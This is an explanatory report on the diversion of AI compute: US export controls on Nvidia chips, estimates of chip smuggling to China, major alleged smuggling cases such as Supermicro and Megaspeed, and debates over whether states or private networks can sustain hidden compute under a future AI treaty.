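# Whether states or non-state groups can divert AI compute for longer

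## What it means to divert AI compute, and who does it

AI compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. The American company Nvidia designs the chips most in demand, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted who may receive the most advanced ones. Diversion means moving compute, or a finished AI model, away from the owner, place or purpose that the rules permit. Smugglers divert chips for profit, and thieves use stolen passwords to run their own jobs on other people's machines. Governments can also divert compute, through intelligence and defence agencies or through firms that act on their orders. Whether governments can do this for longer and on a larger scale than private groups matters for the design of export controls and any future AI treaty, because measures that stop a private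 broker may do little to stop a government.

### Chips, servers and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Most AI chips grew out of graphics cards, so engineers and trade lawyers often call them GPUs (graphics processing units). A server is a computer that holds these chips, usually eight of them, along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. A data centre is a building full of servers, with the electricity supply, cooling and cables to run them. The company that owns the servers often rents them out over the internet to customers who may be on a different continent.

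The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls on chips, describes training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while algorithms evaluate the output and improve it (*Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). The software runs the model on a batch of text, measures how far off its predictions were, slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, and repeats with the next batch. A single Nvidia H100, the chip analysts usually use as a reference, would need about 3,000 years to train Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024. Developers therefore spread the work over thousands of chips, which have to exchange results after every step, so one failed chip or a dip in the power supply can hold up all the others.

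An H100 draws up to 700 watts. With the rest of the server and the cooling, 1,000 of them need somewhat more than a megawatt, day and night. The same guidance recommends additional scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more, which at this rate could power several thousand H100s. Running a trained model is less demanding than training one. Each answer is a small separate job, so scattered chips can do it even if they would be of little use for training.

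Chips differ so much in speed that analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same processing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates chip smuggling to China in *Diversion and resale* (2026) and converts chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. By that measure, 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, equal 126 H100e.

### Four kinds of diversion

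Diversion takes four forms, which differ in what the diverter gets hold of:

- Chips go to an end user whom the rules bar. US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company that was sending it on to China.
- Chips run in a hidden or undeclared facility. An example would be a government that has promised to declare its AI data centres and leaves one off the list.
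- Someone uses another owner's running chips without permission, as when an intruder with a stolen cloud password starts jobs and the owner gets the bill.
- Someone takes a finished model. An employee might copy the weights, which are the numbers learned in training and are enough to run the model. A rival company might instead collect millions of the model's answers through false accounts and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation.

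The Supermicro accusation comes from an indictment, and no court has yet decided the case.

These forms combine easily. Smuggled chips may end up in an undeclared building, and whoever steals a model still needs chips to run it. Renting is harder to classify. When a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, no hardware crosses a border and the owner consents, so this is not hijacking. If the law requires a licence and nobody has one, it is best counted with the first form, because a barred end user is getting the compute. According to a law-firm alert, Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), US officials now take a similar view, treating remote access as a "diversion pathway" that can raise the same concerns as a physical shipment.

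Whether compute has been diverted depends on whose rules apply. Epoch AI points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so a broker in Shenzhen may make the last sale in a series that is criminal in the United States without breaking the law where he works.

### Measuring sustained diversion

A diversion is sustained if it goes on for months or years at a scale that matters for training or running advanced AI. One line of arithmetic makes this measurable:

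computing done = number of chips × useful speed per chip × time

Compute is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on a chip. An H100 can in theory do about 10^15 of them per second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that peak, or 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. Meta reported between 38% and 43% for its Llama 3 training runs.

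An organisation that keeps 1,000 diverted H100s busy for a year (about 3.15×10^7 seconds), at 4×10^14 FLOP per second each, gets 1,000 × 4×10^14 × 3.15×10^7, or roughly 1.3×10^25 FLOP. An intruder who hijacks 100 such chips and loses them after three days gets 100 × 4×10^14 × 2.6×10^5, or about 10^22 FLOP, some 1,200 times less.

Meta reports training Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8×10^25 FLOP on up to 16,000 H100s. The thousand diverted chips would do a third of that computation in their year. The hijacker's three days of compute equal about half an hour on Meta's cluster. Developers have since trained models with much more compute, so even the larger total falls well short of frontier training runs at the end of 2026. It would be ample for adapting an existing model to a new purpose or for running one.

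The formula gives an upper limit more than a forecast, because it treats chips and time as interchangeable when they are only partly so. A thousand chips that can train a large model in one hall with fast links mostly cannot do so when spread across fifty sites. A training run that takes three years is worth less than one that takes three months, because competitors will have moved on to better models before it finishes. A diverter who uses mixed hardware without the maker's support may also fall well below 40%.

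### Who diverts compute

Intelligence and defence agencies, at one end of the range, can employ their own hackers, buy through front companies and classify the whole operation as secret. State-owned firms are less directly controlled. A ministry can give them orders, but much of what they do is ordinary commerce. State-tolerated actors are private firms whose diversion serves a government that knows about it and allows it but doesn't direct it. Brokers buy and resell chips for a margin and may not know or care who the end user is. Criminal groups hijack servers or steal data for money. Insiders are employees of a chip seller, a cloud company or an AI developer who misuse their access for themselves or for any of the other actors.

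Strictly, a state actor is a government body or an organisation acting on its orders, and everyone else is non-state. This distinction is hard to apply because outsiders usually cannot see who gave the order. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out compute, is an example. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 over possible export-control violations, according to an Associated Press report in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions an alleged Chinese spy with links to the company. Neither allegation is proven. But if both were true, and the spy had acted on orders, shipments that look like private smuggling would be at least partly state diversion. Reclassifying them would change a comparison of states with smugglers, even though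 the number of chips stayed the same.

States also differ, so a finding about one may not hold for the others. The United States writes the rules for most advanced chips and has little need to smuggle them. China has a motive to smuggle them and a great deal of money, while North Korea has the same motive but far less money.

"More capable" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an actor obtains more compute, keeps it for longer, or is harder to stop once discovered. By the formula, a group that holds 100,000 H100s for three months and then loses them all has done about 3×10^26 FLOP. A group that keeps 1,000 running for ten years lasts much longer but does less, 1.3×10^26 FLOP, most of it on chips that are by then badly out of date. Neither figure measures how hard a group is to stop after discovery. Police can arrest a broker and seize his stock, whereas a government can refuse inspectors entry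 and carry on.

It also matters whether one counts a single actor or a whole class. Epoch AI estimates that several hundred thousand H100e were smuggled to China through 2025. That total covers a few very large alleged schemes and a market in which reporters found more than 70 distributors, many of them selling dozens of chips at a time. Private smuggling can therefore be very large in total even though most of the people involved operate on a small scale and are easy to replace.

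### What US export controls forbid and allow

The present controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted exports of advanced computing chips, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The agency's stated reason, in its 2025 guidance, is that China uses such chips for weapons design, electronic warfare and faster military decisions. From November 2023, the rules also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they take delivery. The agency restated this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

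According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), by the autumn of 2026 sellers generally needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to send the chips anywhere if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country in "Group D:5", the list of states under a US arms embargo.

A licence requirement, unlike a ban, lets the government approve some exports. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse applications for China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review, with conditions: an independent American laboratory must test each shipment, the seller must list remote users from countries of concern, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed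 half of what American customers receive. The presumption of refusal remained for faster chips. The change may have had little effect, given the headline of a Bloomberg article from 18 November, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

For years, renting was the large exception to the export rules. The agency had advised that providing computing capacity was a service, which the rules didn't cover because the provider ships nothing to the user; WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the advice. Chinese companies used this exception widely. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put rented foreign capacity at 24% of China's AI compute in October 2026, slightly above its figure for smuggled chips, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint as *A game-changing move just gave America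 the edge over China in AI*.

A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows the exception. Suppliers now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that provides companies from China and the other listed countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of peak chip speed. The Vanguard USA relays a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. Running for a year, 750 H100s give about 9×10^24 FLOP, a quarter of what Llama 3.1 took to train. Smaller rentals remain free of this requirement. Data centres networked to work as a single pool count together towards the limit. This makes the limit hard to avoid for training in particular, because a customer who wants to use several sites for one big run has to network them.

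Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an exemption for compute that serves only "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers. It formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The cancellation removed the only entry in the export rules written specifically for AI model weights, though stealing weights can still break laws on trade secrets and computer intrusion.

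How much of the earlier renting was lawful is now disputed. In the preamble to the new rule, the agency maintains that an older provision already covered cases where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the hardware's compute, and it advises companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". The agency's power to regulate renting at all is also in some doubt, because it had urged Congress to pass a law for that purpose. The House of Representatives has passed such a bill, but the Senate has not.

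Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. China's Commerce Ministry has objected that the restrictions break understandings between the two presidents, and Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that their effect will depend on how thoroughly Washington enforces them. The enforcement staff is small, with eight US export-control officers abroad in 2025 and 20 expected by the end of 2026, according to Mint. Some people in the industry told Mint that smaller operators with only Chinese customers may prefer to go into hiding and smuggle their chips into China. Others will get licences or find new tenants. Until the deadline passes, the status of up to a quarter of China's AI compute is unsettled, and some of it could change from permitted use to diversion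 even if no chips move.

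## Three views on who can keep it up longest

Suppose some data-centre operators go into hiding to keep serving Chinese customers. They would be private companies working for profit, but they would also be supplying a country whose government objected to the rule they were evading. Analysts would disagree about what this case shows. Some would expect the operators to fail sooner than a government agency would. Others would consider them the most durable kind of diverter, because whenever one was caught, another would take over its business. A third group would see no point in distinguishing them from the Chinese state, which benefits either way. Most people who hold these views compare states with private groups only in passing, usually while arguing about export controls, AI treaties or computer security.

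### States lead

Those who put states first have four advantages in mind: money, patience, territory that others cannot inspect, and legal cover.

The evidence on money and patience comes mostly from computer security. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts about how attackers might steal model weights, and sorted attackers into five levels, with the best-funded state operations at the top. Of the 38 attack methods it lists, eight are probably feasible only for the top two levels. RAND also warns against judging a state's costs by the price of a single attack. In its example, an attacker who starts from nothing might have to spend $500,000 to obtain one usable flaw in a browser. An agency that has already paid for its tools and staff can reuse them, so one more operation costs it much less. Skilled and well-funded intruders such as state agencies, known in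 security as "advanced persistent threats", also mostly continue for years before anyone discovers them.

This is good evidence about break-ins but only indirect evidence about compute. An intruder who stays in a network for years has hidden some software, which is much easier than hiding thousands of machines and their power supply. RAND's experts also agreed much less about what the most capable attackers can do than about what weaker ones can do.

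Writers on AI treaties also rank states first, but because states have territory. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers how governments could enforce a halt to advanced AI research. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose researchers have drafted a treaty for such a halt. He considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established AI companies, and rogue academics with few resources. The state projects, which he compares to the Manhattan Project, are "highly competent at security" and may have secret data centres and be unknown to the inspectors. He expects the academics to make progress slowly or through some new paradigm, "if at all".

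Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, explain that territory helps states hide compute. Aircraft can photograph a suspicious building in finer detail than satellites and from the side, but a state can close its airspace to them. They also judge states to be "the actor type most likely to operate large concealed facilities". A state may even be able to power such a facility with a naval reactor, which smugglers don't have. According to Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred.

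The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its treaty proposal, Plan A, on the assumption that a state will cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the proposal, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States and China would locate nearly all existing chips, but each would assume that the other had hidden about 1.5% of its compute and was training the most dangerous military AI it could. The planners calculate that so small a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and they want the agreement to have achieved its purpose by then. They are therefore allowing for a state that keeps chips hidden for ten years or longer. One of them writes in AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain uncertain. A commenter on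 AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the post that announced the plan, directly compares states with private groups, saying without giving figures that the two governments could probably "build covert projects with more compute and knowledge than outsiders".

The most pessimistic argument is that a state can give its own violations legal cover. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge, a scholar of arms control, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, oppose any AI treaty with China "because Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that American law would hold American companies to the treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it in China. They add that discovering violations may change little, because the other signatories of the Versailles Treaty knew that Germany was violating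 it and lacked the will to stop it. Dodge and Hochberg rely more on analogy than evidence for their claim about China's intentions. They also disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the article that calls verification "almost impossible" against an adversary.

Dodge and Hochberg's remedy also limits their claim about states. They want the United States to withhold chips and chipmaking tools, because it and its allies control the few places where these come from. If that would work, governments are better able to conceal compute on their own soil than to obtain it.

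A government may also have reasons to continue that a smuggler lacks. In testimony to a US commission on relations with China (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*, 2026), Lohn argued that China has several motives to steal weights, algorithms or chips: to help its own industry, to weaken American companies, and to learn what unreleased models can do. His example was Mythos, a model that Anthropic was then withholding. He said that if China wanted to know what it could do, "they have to steal it". None of these motives depends on the theft making money, so a government might continue after a smuggler would have stopped for lack of profit.

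### Private networks lead in practice

People who think private networks can divert compute for longest point to what investigators have found. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* summarises a Financial Times investigation of the black market that grew after Washington tightened its controls. The reporters found middlemen, independent data-centre operators and ready-built racks for sale on Chinese social media. One Chinese distributor told them that "given the huge profit, arbitrators will always find a way", presumably meaning arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences. Arresting one leaves the price difference in place, so someone else has a reason to take over his customers.

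Private buyers can also change their methods quickly. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a paper critical of export controls, reports that Chinese companies have stockpiled chips before the rules took effect, bought them from illegal dealers or through subsidiaries not yet on the US blacklist, and rented them. The Financial Times found that two companies under US sanctions, iFlytek and SenseTime, were using A100 chips through a cloud provider. Closing one of these routes makes the others more attractive. But *Whack-a-Chip* also describes the physical purchases as limited, so it is better evidence that the supply survives enforcement than that the supply is large.

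The public record of diversion mostly concerns private parties, such as the Supermicro employees whom US prosecutors have charged. This record is doubtful evidence about states. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND concludes that a count of detected operations "would systematically underestimate" the advanced ones. RAND was writing about intrusions, and its warning may apply less to chips, which are physical goods that leave invoices and customs entries behind. Even so, if investigators easily found brokers but rarely found state agencies, brokers would appear to dominate diversion whether or not they did.

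As algorithms improve, a given result requires less compute, and Koopmanschap and Barten write that "more actors can violate an agreement" when that happens. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container, with cooling units like those on ordinary commercial buildings. Scher cites an analysis of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He considers clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". Alexander expects that dangerous AI will one day need only academic-grade hardware, and that treaties will then fail because "anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers".

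Scattered sites might even train a large model together, despite the need for fast links between chips. In his newsletter *Import AI 398*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) reported on work at Google DeepMind that greatly reduced the data that distant sites have to exchange. Much AI policy assumes that governments can control AI by watching large data centres. Clark warned that distributed training could "break this assumption", since "loose federations of computers" might build powerful systems instead.

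This may not favour private groups. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers an evader who collects thousands of chips in small nodes, each below the 16 H100s at which MIRI's draft treaty requires registration. If inspectors found one node, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. MIRI's researcher simulated such networks and proposed a second limit, on the total memory of the chips at a site. He estimates that this limit would nearly double the evader's costs and require five times as many nodes. A secret training run at the frontier would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting every one. These figures are rough because the simulation extrapolates from much smaller published experiments, but a government agency could probably staff and finance that many secret sites more easily than a smuggling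 ring could.

Scher notes that many ideas that work on a few chips fail at larger scale, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more compute and become easier to find. Governments can also use small sites. For now, the argument from small clusters supports an advantage for private groups in small experiments and in running finished models, but much less so in large training runs.

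### The division misleads

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, has traced restricted Nvidia chips through Chinese procurement records, Asian trade data and company registers. C4ADS (2026) concludes that China has shown a "sustained and adaptive ability" to acquire them. It describes traders shipping through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, Chinese universities buying servers from companies without credentials, and Megaspeed, the Singapore importer, whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. It does not describe an intelligence agency moving chips, though most of the universities have links to the government and the defence industry.

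A single purchase can involve all of these relationships. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a university contract for the remote control of a container terminal. The university has also supplied a marine design institute that ultimately belongs to a state-owned defence manufacturer. The contract's purpose sounds civilian, the buyer is a public institution, and the companies that deliver such servers are often private. Whether this is state or non-state diversion depends on which of these facts one looks at.

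Others go further and treat the private parties as instruments of the state. Brazil (2025), in *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition*, calls smuggling "a critical tool" of the Chinese Communist Party for strengthening its defence industry, and says the Party has also used false end users successfully. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, which show the military acquiring advanced American chips, as well as AI models that others had trained on American chips or distilled from American models. By acquiring such models, the military benefits from diverted compute without diverting any itself.

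But a state may gain from diversion without having ordered it. In Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, two American officials drew different conclusions from the Supermicro charges, though neither pointed to an order from Beijing. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, spoke of companies "who work for the Chinese military" and would "lie, cheat or steal" to get American technology. Leland Miller, of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, saw "enormous desperation within the Chinese tech industry", which sounds more like ordinary commercial demand.

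How long diversion lasts depends partly on whether a government merely gains from the trade, ignores it or directs it. If the government merely gains, the supply depends on profit and may shrink when legal chips become cheaper or domestic ones improve. A government that ignores the trade can change its mind and start making arrests. One that directs it can cover losses and replace a broker who goes to prison. Critics of the division between state and non-state diversion are right that one shipment often has both private and public participants, but predicting how long diversion will last still requires knowing which of these relationships holds. Their evidence is also almost entirely about China, so it doesn't show that private and state diversion are equally entangled in other countries.

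### Two dissents

Nvidia disputes the assumption, shared by all three views, that diverted chips are worth having for long. It told the Financial Times that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically". Data centres need service and support, which Nvidia provides only for authorised products. After the Supermicro charges, Nvidia again called diversion a losing proposition, though in the statement Axios quotes it no longer denies that diversion happens.

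The technical half of Nvidia's claim is plausible. Servers break down, and an operator without the maker's help will lose more of them and take longer to make repairs. The economic half depends on what else the buyer can get. A company that can buy legally would be foolish to buy smuggled servers, but a company barred from doing so has to choose between smuggled chips, rented ones and weaker domestic ones. The sales that the Financial Times documented suggest that many buyers think the smuggled chips are worth the price, although they don't show how long the servers ran. Nvidia also has a stake in the claim, because evidence of smuggling helps politicians who want to restrict its exports. If Nvidia is right, private operators suffer most, because they must pay for failures out of their income, while a government can hire engineers, stock spare parts and run the facility at a loss.

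The other dissent is that large secret state projects leak. It comes from the people who fear such projects most, and they are fairly hopeful that someone will talk. MIRI thinks it "impossible to guarantee" that none of the technicians in a big distributed network would report it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) adds that even classified programmes will probably have bought their chips "through traceable channels at some point in the supply chain". Scher's list of ways to find covert projects begins with whistleblowers, whom he would encourage with rewards, anonymity and asylum for their families.

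How hopeful they should be depends partly on the project's size. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Scher himself thinks covert AI research is harder to detect than covert weapons programmes were, because it needs relatively few chips, and chips and data centres are the only inputs with much of a physical footprint. A leak also has to reach someone who can act on it. A government can keep inspectors out, so a leak may expose a state project without stopping it.

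### Where the views part

Seven points divide the people who hold these views:

1. **Who has diverted the most chips so far, and for whom.** A record dominated by independent brokers with commercial customers would favour private networks. If most of the chips reached state bodies, it would be harder to keep the two apart.
2. **Whether hijackers keep other people's servers long enough to matter.** Criminals need little money to start, but their compute is worth little if owners notice within days.
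3. **What only a government can command.** Money, chip factories, power stations and secrecy laws give states a lead only where private groups cannot buy or borrow a substitute.
4. **How large a facility can stay hidden.** Closed territory is most valuable if big sites can escape detection. If only small ones can, states lose much of their advantage.
5. **How long secrets last.** Earlier state programmes and smuggling networks offer a test of two claims, that large projects leak and that private networks replace their losses.
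6. **Whether taking a model replaces taking chips.** A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training, and a hidden training centre then matters less than skill at breaking in.
7. **How much weight the evidence can bear.** Most known cases involve private parties, either because they divert more or because investigators catch them more often.

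## Smuggled AI chips

There is more public evidence of chip smuggling than of any other form of diversion. Prosecutors in the United States, Taiwan and Singapore have charged alleged smugglers, reporters have interviewed sellers in China, and research groups have used the charges and interviews to estimate how many chips were smuggled. Nearly all of this evidence concerns private companies and brokers supplying buyers in China.

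### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's report of April 2026 contains the most detailed estimate. Epoch AI began by adding up the chips that prosecutors or journalists said smugglers had diverted or companies could not account for in 2024 and 2025. The sum was almost 300,000 H100e, about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. This could be too high, because courts have tested few of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China, or too low, because it leaves out undetected smuggling.

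To correct for both errors, the analysts discounted the doubtful allegations and then allowed for the detection rate, the share of all diversion that investigators or reporters discover. In simplified form:

smuggled chips = credible alleged chips ÷ detection rate

Even a rough estimate of the total depends heavily on the detection rate. The cases on Epoch AI's list add up to 282,000 H100e, including 141,000 in the Supermicro case and 111,000 in the Megaspeed case. Suppose that three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, and that 80% of the reporting is accurate, which is Epoch AI's median assumption. That leaves about 150,000 H100e. If investigators discover 10% of all diversion, the true total is 1.5 million. If they discover 25%, it is 600,000, and if they discover 80%, it is 190,000. Epoch AI's model, which repeatedly draws random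 values for every uncertain input, gives a median of about 530,000. Its analysts are 90% confident that the total is between 180,000 and 1.6 million.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of about 25% draws on figures for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI thinks these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a chip smuggler usually exposes earlier shipments. It gives the upper end of its range as 80% in the main text and 60% in a note. Using 60% in the rough calculation above would raise the smallest total from 190,000 to 250,000 and leave the middle total unchanged.

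If 25% of smuggled compute has been discovered, another 450,000 H100e has not, which is three times the amount credibly reported. The undiscovered compute could be thousands of small deals, or three or four more operations as large as the alleged Supermicro scheme. But operations of that size are hard to overlook. According to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), the alleged front company in that scheme provided 5% of Supermicro's revenue from 2024 to 2025. If investigators find large schemes more easily than small ones, they may already have found well over a quarter of the total volume, and Epoch AI's figure would be too high.

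Epoch AI's second estimate starts from the market inside China. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an amount for buyers who arrange their own imports. It assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The interval is wide mainly because the largest plausible seller sells almost 60 times as many chips as the smallest, and nobody knows how many large sellers there are.

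Combining the two gives Epoch AI's main estimate, a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time, roughly a third of China's, and about as much as the American developer xAI had. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

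The two estimates share some of their sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, Supermicro servers appear repeatedly in the Financial Times' account of black-market sales in China, and some of them may be the same machines that American prosecutors describe.

Two earlier estimates were somewhat lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended this work to 2025. Epoch AI dates his estimate to April 2025, which is probably a mistake, since CNAS published its report in June. The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's comparison.

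| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more in H100e than in number of chips because Epoch AI thinks smugglers handled newer models. It assumes that B200s and B300s, which are much faster than the H100, made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. The three estimates are also related, since Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its market model from CNAS. Their similarity is therefore better evidence that the method gives stable results than that the results are right.

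As a different kind of check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. A seller can easily advertise chips that he only hopes to obtain, or that another seller is also advertising.

### The largest cases

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of the H100e on Epoch AI's list of a dozen cases, so the list's total depends largely on whether the allegations about these two companies are true.

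In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro, a Californian server maker: Wally Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the board; Steven Chang, who ran the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor. According to the charges, as reported in iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told a company in Southeast Asia what to order. Supermicro delivered the servers to that company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically claim that about $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also say in the indictment that most of the servers went there, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them arrived.

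Prosecutors also describe how the alleged scheme lasted about two years. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises in August 2025. Prosecutors say these were non-working dummies and the real servers were already in China. If so, the scheme got past at least one inspection because the inspectors counted the machines without testing them.

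Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), which cites a court filing of 9 October. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November and adds that he must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its rules. Sun's plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it does not establish Liaw's part in it or how much of the $2.5 billion went to China.

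Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents out compute, is under suspicion largely because Nvidia found fewer GPUs at its sites than it had reportedly imported. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion, but Nvidia found only about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or in buildings that Nvidia didn't check. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them.

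On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The department's rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. It did not claim that any diversion had taken place. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation. Singapore's police are also investigating. In Malaysia, where a Megaspeed subsidiary rents space in data centres, officials are checking whether the subsidiary re-exported chips. They have never granted it the export permit that Malaysian law has required since July 2025, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia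 anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The next case became public after Epoch AI had finished its list. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a small computer company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announces charges of smuggling servers to China through third countries. (It calls the technology "Super Intelligence", or SI, because an executive order that week had renamed artificial intelligence. American documents from October 2026 onwards may use either term.) According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, two Malaysian shipping companies paid Lui's firm more than $176 million in 2024. In one order, the firm bought 27 H100 servers for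 about $7.6 million. At that price, with the usual eight chips per server, $300 million would buy roughly 8,500 H100s, which would make this one of the larger known cases. No court has tested the charges. The shipments allegedly took place in 2023 and 2024, and the public learned of them two years or more later, so other cases from the same period may still be under investigation.

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung indicted a group that includes one Nvidia employee and two Supermicro employees. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports nine defendants, but Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives eight in its headline. According to EconoTimes, the case concerns 130 servers with B300 chips, 74 of which allegedly entered China. Those 74 servers probably held about 600 chips, a small number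 compared with the Supermicro case. But the B300 is among Nvidia's newest chips, so smugglers were apparently not limited to old stock.

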